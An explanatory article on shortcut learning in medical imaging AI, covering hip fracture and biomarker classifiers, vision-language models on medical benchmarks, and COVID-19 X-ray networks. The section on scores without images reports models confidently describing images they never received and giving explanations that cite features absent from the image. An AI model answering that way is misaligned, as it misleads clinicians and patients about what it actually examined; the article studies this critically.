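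Signs of treatment are not always a shortcut. In MURA, a collection of arm and hand X-rays, the label "abnormal" covers metal plates and screws from earlier operations, so a network that recognises the metal is detecting something it is meant to detect. But the metal can still make the overall score misleading. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' network had an AUC of 0.91 overall, but 0.98 for images with metal and 0.76 for those with worn joints.

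### Urgent requests and broken hips

Medical decisions can also affect an image without adding any object to it. A doctor who strongly suspects a broken hip may ask for an urgent X-ray, and the patient may then go to a different department with a different machine.

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) studied 23,602 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals, about 3% of which had a fracture label. The data also included five facts about each patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and any recent fall) and 14 about how the hospital had handled the X-ray, such as the machine, the department and the urgency of the request. Classifiers predicted each of these facts from the image better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the X-ray machine's model, 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the request as a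 priority, and 0.78 for the fracture.

How the hospital handled the X-ray strongly predicted fractures. A model given only the handling details known when the X-ray was taken reached an AUC of 0.89. Adding the image did not improve its predictions.

Badgeley and colleagues built several test sets to find out how much the image classifier depended on such clues. Each set contained the same 207 X-rays with fractures and about as many without. They chose the X-rays without fractures at random for one set, and from patients who resembled the fracture patients more and more closely for the others. The sensitivities and specificities below come from a 2018 preprint, *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*.

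| Patients without fractures | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.77 | 75% | 77% |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 | 78% | 66% |
| Similar on all five patient facts | 0.67 | 75% | 55% |
| Similar on patient facts and hospital handling | 0.52 | 74% | 37% |

Sensitivity hardly changed, as expected when the fractures are the same. The AUC fell because the classifier raised more false alarms about patients who resembled those with fractures. In the last test set, it reported a fracture in 74% of patients who had one and 63% of those who did not, and its AUC was no better than guessing.

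A classifier that detected the break itself should have kept its score, because the break was still present in one group and absent from the other. The network from Adelaide did keep its score, with an AUC of 0.99 on both the random and the fully matched test sets. Its developers had about twice as many training images, 12% of which showed fractures. They had also trained it to zoom in on the hip joint, which removed the edges of the picture and preserved fine detail. But the Adelaide data had fewer patient details to match on, so the test was less strict.

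The Mount Sinai classifier was deliberately simple. Before training the final step, the team shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels and reduced it to ten numbers, which may have removed thin fracture lines. The result shows that a hip classifier can reach an AUC of 0.78 on a normal test with no measurable ability to detect fractures. Because this classifier was so simple, we can't infer from it how common the problem is among hip classifiers.

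Checking for obvious differences between patients, such as age and sex, would not have exposed this, since matching on those two barely changed the AUC. Matching on symptoms as well happened to even out the fracture rate between the two most-used machines. This is consistent with staff sending patients with different symptoms to different machines, and with the image then containing evidence of that decision.

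Badgeley and colleagues accept that such clues may be harmless, or even helpful, if a program makes the diagnosis on its own. They become a problem when a doctor combines the program's answer with what they already know. Suppose a doctor hears that a patient has fallen and puts the chance of a fracture at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If the program's answer normally multiplies the odds by four, the doctor will revise them to 1 to 1, or 50%. But if the answer was high only because the fall had led to an urgent request, the doctor has counted the fall twice, and the chance is still 20%.

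The researchers simulated this by combining the image classifier with a separate model of the patient facts, as if the two gave independent evidence. The combination had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a single model trained on both the image and the patient facts. The difference is small, but the AUC would not show whether the estimated chances were too high.

### One mutation in place of another

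The misleading clue can also be part of the disease. A pathologist examines thin, stained slices of a cancer patient's tumour under a microscope and usually grades the tumour by how abnormal its cells look. Choosing a drug may also require a molecular test for a biomarker, a measurable property of the tumour such as a mutation in a gene. Several research groups have trained networks to predict biomarkers from images of the stained slices, which would be faster and cheaper than molecular testing.

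*Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson and colleagues, 2026) examined what such networks learn, using data from 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial (womb lining) cancer. The aim was to distinguish an "ideal" model, which uses only the biomarker's own effects on the tissue, from one that also uses other properties of the tumour (*Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?*, The Pathologist, 2026).

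A biomarker rarely varies independently of everything else. In colorectal cancer, for example, mutations in a gene called BRAF are more common in tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI). These tumours have a fault in DNA repair, which causes short repeated stretches of DNA to change length. A network that learns to recognise MSI can therefore predict BRAF mutations fairly well without detecting any effect of the BRAF mutation itself. Suppose 1,000 patients have these (invented) results:

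| | BRAF mutation | No BRAF mutation |
|---|---|---|
| MSI | 60 | 90 |
| No MSI | 40 | 810 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

A perfect detector of MSI would flag 60% of the tumours with a BRAF mutation and 10% of those without one, so its AUC as a test for BRAF mutations would be 0.75. But among the 150 tumours with MSI, it would give every tumour the same result, as it would among the 850 without MSI, so its AUC for BRAF within either group would be 0.5. Measuring the AUC separately in each group therefore shows that the detector provides no information about BRAF beyond MSI status.

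Dawood and colleagues applied this reasoning to real networks. They worked out which biomarkers tended to occur together or exclude each other, then scored each network within groups of patients who were alike in a related property, such as another biomarker, the tumour's grade or its total number of mutations. Scores for BRAF fell substantially when they separated patients by MSI, and scores for MSI fell when they separated them by BRAF.

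Grade had a similar effect. In replies to referees, published in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* (2026), Dawood and colleagues report how well models predicted mutations in TP53, a gene that normally helps to prevent tumours. For breast cancer, the AUC was 0.84 across all patients but about 0.73 within a single grade. The team had trained a separate model for each grade, so smaller training sets may explain some of that drop. They are less likely to explain the drop for endometrial cancer, where the team reports each predictor's score on all patients and on high-grade tumours alone. The AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.77 for one type of model and from 0.83 to 0.77 for another.

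One referee asked whether the team's choice of networks caused the problem. Dawood and colleagues therefore added models based on TITAN, a network trained on about 330,000 slides and their reports. Scores were still lower within groups, even when a model predicted several biomarkers at once and could have learned how they were related. Another referee suspected differences between populations, but the pattern remained when the team looked only at the 717 White patients with breast cancer. The AUC for the oestrogen receptor, a protein that helps doctors decide whether to use hormone treatment, was 0.85 overall and 0.66 in the lowest-grade tumours.

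The associations between biomarkers and grade can also differ between collections of patients. One TP53 predictor had an AUC of 0.70 for high-grade endometrial tumours in the collection used to train it, but 0.36, worse than guessing, for those in a second collection. Dawood and colleagues attribute the drop to a difference in how often high-grade tumours had TP53 mutations in the two collections. This can't fully explain the drop, because all the tumours in this comparison were high-grade. The predictor may have responded to finer differences in the appearance of the cells, or to another property associated with the mutation.

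University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reports that, for certain biomarkers, the networks scored just over 80%, compared with around 75% for a prediction based only on the grade a pathologist had assigned. The university calls these figures accuracy, but the study mainly used AUC, so they probably correspond to AUCs of about 0.80 and 0.75. Since guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, grade alone would account for about five-sixths of the networks' advantage over guessing, although this does not prove that the networks relied on grade.

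More data of the same kind might not solve the problem. To learn the separate effect of each biomarker, a network needs enough patients whose biomarkers do not follow the usual pattern, such as people with a BRAF mutation but no MSI. Some combinations are rare, and Dawood and colleagues consider it impractical to collect nearly all of them from existing patient groups.

### Useful signs that cannot choose a drug

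One reply is that correlated signs such as grade and MSI are real properties of the tumour, unlike ink and chest drains, which come from a doctor's decisions. *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers*, a review of 110 studies, concludes that ordinary slides contain molecular information that networks can extract. A TP53 mutation may even raise the grade by making cells look more abnormal, in which case a network that responds to those cells is using an effect of the mutation. Comparing only tumours of the same grade would then remove part of the signal that the network was supposed to find. A lower score within a grade therefore shows that the prediction depends on features linked to grade, but not that those features are irrelevant to the mutation.

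An indirect sign can also be useful when a laboratory cannot test everyone. In the invented table, 10% of all patients have a BRAF mutation, but 40% of those with MSI do. If the laboratory has only 150 tests, testing the patients with MSI will find 60 mutations, while testing patients chosen at random will find about 15. Dawood and colleagues support such uses, including deciding whom to test first and screening slides for drug research, as long as a molecular test confirms the result.

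Such a prediction cannot replace the molecular test when a doctor chooses a drug. MSI is a reason to consider drugs that help the immune system attack the tumour, such as pembrolizumab, while the common BRAF mutation V600E calls for drugs that block the mutated protein and related growth signals. If doctors used the MSI detector to select patients for BRAF drugs, 90 of the 150 patients they selected would not have the mutation, and 40 patients who did have it would not get the drugs.

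## Do large models trained on images and text have the same problem?

Each classifier described so far sorted images into a few categories that its developers had fixed in advance. A vision-language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, takes an image and a written question and writes an answer. Its developers have already trained it on vast collections of text and images, a stage called pretraining, so a user can ask about a new disease without training anything. Researchers compare these models on standard test sets called benchmarks, which are usually public. A typical medical benchmark pairs each image with a yes-or-no question or a choice of four or five answers.

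An X-ray classifier can only find shortcuts in the picture, but a vision-language model can also find them in the written question. The question "Which lung has collapsed?" reveals that one has. If a question describes an elderly smoker who is coughing blood, and only one of the five options is a cancer, the model hardly needs the picture. Even "Is there a pneumothorax?" is a clue if most of the test's questions are about findings that are present.

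### Scores without the images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 (all since replaced by newer versions) on questions from six benchmarks, three of them medical, first with the images and then without them. Without the images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy, and the share tended to be highest on the medical benchmarks.

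These percentages overstate the problem because they don't subtract the score expected from guessing. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), for example, a model scored 63% on the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD and 51% when the images were blank, so it kept 81% of its score. But the version of VQA-RAD that Asadi and colleagues used has only yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would give a score of about 50%.

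Benchmarks with five options per question are more informative, since guessing gets only 20%. Asadi and colleagues report results for three models on two of these, MicroVQA (microscope images) and MedXpertQA-MM (difficult clinical questions). They also removed every question that any of the three models had answered correctly without the image, then scored the models on the remaining questions with the images included.

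| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | With images, remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA: GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA: Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM: GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM: Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 52.3% |

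All the scores without images are well above 20%, so the models can answer many questions from the words alone. Asadi and colleagues also write that the words contributed more to every model's accuracy than the images did. Gemini 3 Pro's results on MedXpertQA-MM do not support this, because the model scored 37.9% without images and the images added 39.9 points.

The removal left only 240 of 1,042 questions in MicroVQA and 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM. Some of the removed questions contained no clue to the answer and were removed only because a model guessed correctly. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of the questions. The benchmarks lost 77% and 74% of their questions, so luck cannot explain all of the removals.

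The last column also contains evidence that the models do use images. All three models got every remaining question wrong without the image, so a model that ignored the image and repeated its earlier answers would score zero. The models' answers vary from one run to the next, which might raise their scores somewhat, but is very unlikely to explain the 39% to 52% they got on MedXpertQA-MM. On MicroVQA the scores are close to guessing, so they are weak evidence of whether the models use the images.

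The most extreme result came from a model that cannot process images. Asadi and colleagues took a small text-only version of Qwen 2.5 and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a very large benchmark of chest X-ray questions, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading vision-language models in the comparison, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The comparison with radiologists was uneven, because the model was trained on questions from the same source and the radiologists presumably were not. Still, the model got the top score on an i.i.d. test without using signs of disease in the X-rays, since it never received them.

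To find questions that a model can answer without the image, benchmark builders often tell the model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. When Asadi and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1, it scored lower on all three benchmarks they tried than when they left the image out without saying so. Builders who rely on guessing will therefore miss some of these questions. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works in a different mode when it assumes an image is there, but they did not examine its internal workings, and the instruction may only have made it more cautious.

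Models also describe images they have not been given. Asadi and colleagues call this the mirage effect, and tested for it by sending models 200 questions without images, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered over 60% of the time on average without mentioning the missing image or expressing doubt. Asked to identify the tissue on a nonexistent slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) found similar rates, 57% to 75%, in 14 models. Such answers are dangerous if an upload fails, but they do not show what a model does with an image it has received.

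### Changing one part of the question at a time

Gu (2025) tested models by altering benchmark questions in ways that should have a predictable effect. Nature Medicine published the study in June 2026 as *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*, but the figures below come from the 2025 preprint. The main models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4o, all since superseded.

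The first test removed the images from quiz questions published by two medical journals, JAMA and the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM). A model that relies on the images should lose accuracy without them. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA questions and from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions. Doctors who reviewed the benchmarks judged that most of the JAMA questions could be answered from the text alone, so the small drop on JAMA is not necessarily a fault in the model.

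Gu therefore selected NEJM questions that require the image. Without the image, a model should score about 20%, the rate for guessing among five options. Three further tests changed the answer options without changing the correct answer. The table gives the results for GPT-5.

| Answer options | Without image | With image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| In a new order | 32.0% | 70.9% |
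| One wrong option replaced by "unknown" | 42.9% | 71.7% |
| All four wrong options replaced by others | 20.0% | 90.9% |

Reordering the options should not affect the score, so the drop without the image suggests that GPT-5 got some of its points from the position of the answer. The rise with "unknown" is weaker evidence. Ruling out that option leaves four choices instead of five, which raises the score for guessing from 20% to 25%, about the same gain as GPT-5's.

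When Gu replaced all four wrong options, GPT-5 without the image did no better than chance. If it had memorised the answers, it could still have picked them out, so its earlier advantage probably came from the original set of options. With the image, it got 90.9% of the same questions right, 71 points more than without it. That gain can only have come from the image, and the new wrong options must have been easy to rule out by looking at it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 showed much the same pattern. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on the original questions without the image because it usually declined to answer, as a doctor would want it to.

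Another test replaced the image with one that supported an originally wrong option, so a model should have changed its answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu treats the fall as a failure, which makes sense only if the second score counts the option supported by the new image as correct. If so, the models chose that option about half the time, far more often than they would have by guessing. The rest of the question stayed the same and may still have supported the original answer.

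Finally, Gu examined the models' explanations. Some correct answers came with descriptions of features that were not in the image, so a convincing explanation is poor evidence that a model got its answer from the image. Asking models to reason step by step also lowered accuracy on VQA-RAD and the NEJM questions for every model except o4-mini.

### Passing without the image, or ignoring it

If a model can pass a benchmark without the images, the benchmark doesn't require them, but the model may still use an image when it has one. Similarly, a person could pass a badly written exam on a museum's paintings without visiting the museum, but that doesn't mean that visitors who pass didn't look at the paintings.

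Testing the second claim requires changing the image while keeping the question the same. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, ran this test on systems that anyone can download. They asked each system whether a finding was present in a chest X-ray, then replaced the X-ray with another patient's. A correct answer should stay the same if the new patient has the same label for that finding, and change if the new patient has the opposite label. The table shows how many of each system's correct answers changed, and its accuracy on the full set of 2,548 questions.

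| System | Accuracy | Changed, same label | Changed, opposite label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (receives no image) | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |

LLaVA-Med-7B did ignore the image, since it answered yes to every question. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about equally often whether or not the label had changed, so the image affected its answers but did not help it answer correctly. The top three systems used the image, but imperfectly. When the new X-ray made the opposite answer correct, Gemma-4-26B still kept almost half of the answers it had gotten right on the original. Some of these errors may come from a general difficulty reading X-rays rather than from ignoring the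 new one.

One part of the benchmark was easy to pass without the images, although Gemma-4-26B was using them. In its 452 questions, the finding was always present, so a program that always answered yes would have scored 100%. The text-only system scored 91.8%, 4.5 points more than Gemma-4-26B. Lotfinia and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 50% for any constant answer. Across all the questions about whether a finding was present, the text-only system had a balanced accuracy of 49.4%, while the systems that used the image scored between 62% and 69%.

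A model may also use an image less when it comes with text that is easier to read. *ModaLens* (2026) swapped the X-rays in 3,199 cases, with and without a written report beside them. MedGemma-4B changed its answer 19% of the time without a report and about a sixth as often with one. Qwen3.5-9B changed 14.5% of its answers when it had no report, but its new answers matched the new X-rays no better than chance. A changed answer shows only that the image had an effect, so testing whether the model read the image correctly requires comparing its answer with the new label.

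### Newer models

Claims that a model neglects its images apply only to the model tested, so researchers have to check them again for each new one. Most of the models in *Mirage* and in Gu's tests were about a year old or more by late 2026, and later ones may have overcome these problems. Newer models do little to fix the benchmarks, however, because a question that gives away its answer still does so when a better model reads it, and a model that is better with language may find more of the clues.

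*Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Gurram, 2026) tested nine leading models at the end of October 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer versions, but the tested models are still close to the state of the art. Gurram took images with a known lesion, such as a polyp in the bowel or a tumour in the brain, and used software to make two edited copies of each. In the first, plausible tissue was painted over the lesion. In the second, a patch of the same shape was painted over elsewhere and the lesion was left alone. A model that uses the image should report no lesion in the first copy and a lesion in the second.

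When the lesion was there, the models answered 83% to 89% of the questions correctly. When it was gone, they still reported it 41% to 62% of the time. They denied the finding, or referred the case to a doctor, 27 to 47 percentage points more often when the lesion was gone than when the patch was elsewhere. A model that ignored the image would show no such difference, so these models use their images, though the question still strongly influences their answers.

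The size of the problem depends on how well the software removed the lesions. Gurram showed some of the images to two trainee physicians who did not know which had been altered, and they still reported the finding in 54.7% of their readings of the erased images. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore be correct responses to traces of disease. The evidence is strongest for bowel images, where the physicians' readings suggested that the erasure had worked, yet the leading models still reported 45% of the erased polyps.

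Gurram also trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on pairs of images with and without the lesion. The model falsely reported only 1% of the erased polyps as present. But on new data from elsewhere, it missed all 48 cases of pneumothorax, which only four images had shown in the first stage of its training. After retraining with more pneumothorax patients, it found 53 of 100 cases. Training a model not to report absent findings can also make it miss real ones, so a low rate of false reports does not show that it can detect a finding.

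*Trick-or-Treat* (Banerjee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows current models relying too much on an image. It paired 40 real chest X-rays with computer-generated photographs of patients. Half of the photographs showed a sign of the disease that the X-ray suggested, and the other half showed something harmless that looked similar. GPT-6 Astra correctly described a birthmark when given only the photograph, but called it a bruise when the photograph came with an X-ray that suggested an injury.

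GPT-6 Astra wrongly reported a significant abnormality in 37.5% of the harmless photographs when they were shown alone, and in 57.5% when the X-ray was added. Claude Fable 5.1's rate rose from 25% to 45%, and Gemini 4 Argon's rose from 35% to 45%, though with only 40 photographs Gemini's rise could be chance. When the photograph did match the X-ray, the models made fewer errors than with the photograph alone, and GPT-6 Astra's error rate fell from 15% to 2.5%. A tendency to interpret the two images as agreeing would produce both results. A benchmark that contained only matching pairs would reward that tendency, and the resulting score would look like skill at reading photographs.

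The wording of some tasks gives few clues to the answer. *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (2026) asked models whether an MRI scan and a PET scan lined up. The most recent models mostly did best, and GPT-6 Astra did well throughout. These results are better evidence of progress in reading medical images than a higher score on a benchmark that a text-only model can pass.

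### Chest drains in MedCLIP

A model that uses the image may still use the wrong part of it, as the earlier networks did with chest drains. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) looked for this in MedCLIP, a medical model from 2022 that learned from X-rays and text. MedCLIP is much simpler than a general model such as GPT-6 Astra. It turns an image and a piece of text into lists of numbers and measures how well the two lists match, but it does not write answers.

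Pedersen and colleagues attached 17 probes to the part of MedCLIP that processes images. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict the label from the output of one layer, while the network stays fixed. Comparing the probes shows at which depth a confident prediction becomes possible. Earlier work on networks trained with artificial shortcuts had found that noise spread over the whole image raised confidence in the early layers, while a small coloured square raised it in the later ones. The MedCLIP researchers expected scanner differences to behave like the noise and chest drains to behave like the square.

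On the National Institutes of Health X-rays, the probes' confidence about pneumothorax stayed low until the 13th of 16 blocks of layers and then rose, as the researchers had expected for drains. Among patients without a pneumothorax, confidence was higher when the X-ray had a drain label. But a collapsed lung is also a local feature, so confidence might rise late even in a network that looked only at the lung. In addition, confidence here is only a prediction's distance from 50%, so it doesn't show whether the prediction leans towards disease or health.

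The final scores show little sign of a drain shortcut. The AUC was 0.839 for all patients, 0.812 for those without a drain and 0.840 for those with one. The gap between the last two is much smaller than the one Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found in an older network, though the two comparisons may differ in which healthy patients they include. By the published counts, 63% of the patients with a pneumothorax and 46% of the others had a drain label, so a rule that used only this label would have an AUC of about 0.59. The drain labels are doubtful, because software produced those for the healthy patients. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five images and found that three had a visible drain but were labelled "no drain".

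They repeated the experiment on PadChest, a Spanish collection, and compared two makes of scanner. For an enlarged heart, the AUC was 0.905 and the confidence curves did not suggest a shortcut. For pneumothorax, confidence rose early, as it had with the artificial noise. But one scanner supplied only four of the pneumothorax cases in the test set, and its images also carried a letter "R" that the model could have used as a clue. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that MedCLIP uses shortcuts. A firmer test would change the drain or the scanner's traces in an image and check whether the prediction changes.

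## Does success at another hospital settle the matter?

The usual safeguard against shortcuts is an external test, on patients from other hospitals. A classifier that relies on recognising its home hospital, as the pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues seemed to, should do worse elsewhere. But a classifier's score can hold up at another hospital even if it hasn't learned the disease, and can fall for reasons other than a shortcut.

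### COVID-19 images from two sources

Early in the pandemic, public X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce, so many developers took positive images from one collection and negative images from another. Every consistent difference between the collections then matched the label perfectly, like a metal token that appears on all the diseased images and none of the healthy ones.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset to see what classifiers learn from it. The figures below come from the 2020 preprint of the study, which Nature Machine Intelligence published in 2021. The positive images came from GitHub-COVID, a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific articles and websites. The negative images were the 112,120 X-rays of ChestX-ray14, all from one American hospital.

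The team also built a better matched dataset from the Valencia region of Spain. It combined 96,270 negative images from PadChest with 1,596 positive ones from BIMCV-COVID-19+, two collections published by the same research group. Some differences remained, since the PadChest images came from a single hospital, while the positive images came from several hospitals and a later period.

DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each dataset, then tested them on new patients from the same dataset and on patients from the other one. DeGrave and colleagues give an average AUC that fell from 0.992 to 0.76 in one direction and from 0.995 to 0.70 in the other. They describe the networks trained on the mixed American and internet images as losing half their performance. This makes sense if performance means the advantage over guessing:

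$$\frac{0.992 - 0.76}{0.992 - 0.5} = 0.47 \qquad \frac{0.995 - 0.70}{0.995 - 0.5} = 0.60$$

The researchers had expected the Valencia data to offer fewer shortcuts because all the images were collected in one region, but networks trained on it also did much worse on the other dataset.

### Simpler explanations

A fall like this could have causes other than shortcuts, and DeGrave and colleagues checked several. Large networks may be especially prone to picking up incidental features, so the team tried a smaller network and a very simple classifier that used 1,024 fixed features of each image. The gap between internal and external scores did not shrink, and it also remained when the networks learned to detect only COVID-19 instead of 15 conditions. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team audited hundreds of networks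 and that network design made little difference, while the choice of data made a large difference.

Another possibility was that "COVID-19" meant different things in the two datasets. X-rays in scientific articles tend to show the disease clearly. The Valencia labels came from laboratory tests for the virus or for antibodies, and an infected person can have a normal X-ray. A classifier that had correctly learned the visible signs would miss such people. DeGrave and colleagues therefore counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap persisted.

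They conclude that shortcuts are the best remaining explanation. The checks do not rule out every alternative, because the visible cases in one dataset may still have been more severe than those in the other. Changing the images provided stronger evidence.

### Swapped markers and moved shoulders

To find features worth changing, the team used saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influence a classifier's output. The maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they also marked the letters or tokens that show left and right, the corners of the image, and the shoulders. The shoulders tended to reach the top edge in the positive images and were slightly lower in the negative ones.

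The researchers then swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image, and moved the shoulders of a negative image into its top corners. The table shows the network's outputs as probabilities, converted from the log odds in the preprint.

| Change | Estimated chance of COVID-19 before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Negative image receives the positive image's marker | about 1 in 1,000,000 | about 50% |
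| Positive image receives the negative image's marker | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Shoulders moved up in a negative image | about 1 in 76,000 | 0.8% |

Any edit to an image might change a network's output, so the team repeated each change 1,000 times with random patches of the same size. According to the reported p-values, at most four of the 1,000 random patches had a larger effect than changing the marker or the shoulders.

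The networks therefore responded to features that have nothing to do with the disease. But these figures come from single images, and two of the three changes would not have altered the diagnosis at a threshold of 50%. We cannot work out from them how much of the AUC depended on markers or shoulders. The networks may also have learned some real signs of COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues trained another program to make negative X-rays look positive. It altered markers and image edges, but it also made the lungs paler, as the disease does. The classifiers usually labelled the altered images positive.

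The team's computer science school reported evidence that multiple hospitals had installed one such classifier, COVID-Net, though perhaps only for research (Allen School, 2021). DeGrave thought clinical use was rare, since hospitals mostly relied on laboratory tests.

### Shortcuts that travel

In this case the external test exposed a problem. DeGrave and colleagues argue that a good external score would not have cleared the networks, because some shortcuts also work at the new hospital. The argument has three premises:

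1. At both hospitals, some feature other than the visible signs of the disease is more common in images with a positive label.
2. A network can recognise this feature in images from both hospitals.
3. The classifier gives a higher estimate when the feature is present.

If all three are true, the feature can raise the external score as well as the internal one. A classifier that detected no disease could then score better than chance at a hospital that supplied none of its training data.

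DeGrave and colleagues have good evidence that networks can recognise such features elsewhere. They trained networks to identify a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam passed through the chest from the front or the back (the projection). The networks also did both tasks well on the other dataset.

Recognising a feature is not enough, though, if its association with the disease changes. Staff often X-ray very ill patients from the front, because those patients cannot easily take up the standard position. In the Valencia data, 58.1% of the images in the COVID-19 collection were frontal in this sense, against 4.7% of those in PadChest. In the other dataset the order was reversed, with 26% in GitHub-COVID and 40% in ChestX-ray14. The AUC of a rule that uses only one yes-or-no feature is

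$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1 + p - q}{2}$$

where *p* is the share of positive images with the feature and *q* the share of negative ones. If the collections' shares hold for their positive and negative images, a rule that treats a beam from the front as a sign of COVID-19 scores 0.77 in Valencia. On the American and internet images it scores 0.43, worse than guessing. Any use the networks made of projection would therefore have lowered their external scores in this experiment.

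Patient positioning is a better example of a shortcut that can also work at another hospital. The preprint's average images show similar differences in positioning between positive and negative cases in both datasets, and the shoulder experiment suggests that the networks responded to these differences. Sex is a hypothetical example, and probably a weak shortcut by itself. If 60% of infected patients and 50% of the others were men at every hospital, a rule based on sex would score only 0.55.

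To reach 0.76 without detecting disease, a classifier would need a feature with a much stronger association, such as one that also at the new hospital appears in 76% of positive images and 24% of negative ones. Some traces of medical care come close to this, such as the chest drains in the collection that Li and colleagues examined.

The argument therefore shows that a classifier can do well at another hospital while relying on shortcuts, and it gives a reason to look for shortcuts that arise from common medical practice. It does not measure how much they contribute to a particular external score. DeGrave and colleagues go further and attribute only a minority of their networks' performance to real signs of disease. They reason that half of the performance disappeared at the new hospitals and that shortcuts may account for part of the rest. This assumes that the lost half came entirely from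 shortcuts, and they did not measure the contribution of shortcuts that also worked at the new hospitals.

An external test works best when it breaks the association that a shortcut depends on. *SpurBreast* (2025) describes networks trained on breast MRI scans in which the strength of the scanner's magnet was associated with the label. Accuracy was close to 100% on validation scans with the same association but about 50% on test scans without it. When the associated feature was ethnicity, menopausal status or type of surgery, test accuracy stayed above 70%. Data from a new hospital may break one association and preserve another, so a steady score rules out only the shortcuts that would have failed there.

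Success at another hospital can still be valuable evidence. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.82 on later patients from the home hospital system and 0.79 to 0.82 on three outside datasets. The outside patients and makes of equipment differed greatly from those in training, so the classifier probably didn't rely heavily on traces of one scanner. With the same threshold throughout, its sensitivity was 51% on the home patients and 45% to 52% on the outside datasets. Its performance was consistent, but at that threshold it missed about half of the infected patients in each dataset.

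### When hospitals label the same image differently

A poor score at another hospital does not show that a classifier learned a shortcut if that hospital uses the labels differently. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) argue in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* that such differences in labelling are the main reason chest X-ray classifiers transfer badly.

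Let *x* be an image and *y* its label. A new hospital may have different images, which changes *p(x)*, or a different prevalence, which changes *p(y)*. Cohen and colleagues are concerned with concept shift, a change in *p(y | x)*, the chance that a given image receives a given label. A classifier trained at the first hospital has learned that hospital's *p(y | x)*. If radiologists at the second hospital would label the same image differently, even a classifier that perfectly copies the first hospital's judgement will make errors there.

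Cohen and colleagues trained networks on four of the largest public collections, with more than 200,000 X-rays in all, and tested each network on the others' images. An enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and fluid around them transferred well, while "infiltration", a vague word for something pale in the lung, transferred worst. Between PadChest and ChestX-ray14, a high output for infiltration even tended to mean that the other collection's label was negative. If changes in the images were the only problem, the team would have expected all findings to suffer to a similar degree.

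One of the problems seems to be that ChestX-ray14 uses the label "pneumonia" differently from other collections. A network trained on ChestX-ray14 did poorly on pneumonia in the other collections, and networks trained on those collections did poorly on ChestX-ray14 but well elsewhere. When other groups relabelled some of the ChestX-ray14 images, their pneumonia labels agreed very little with the originals. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive answers that are correct and runs from 0% to 100%, was as low as 10%.

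Cohen and colleagues also compared the networks' predictions with one another. For some findings, networks trained on different collections made very similar predictions but had low AUCs. If several independently trained networks make the same prediction for a patient and the label differs, the label may be wrong, although the networks could be relying on the same shortcut.

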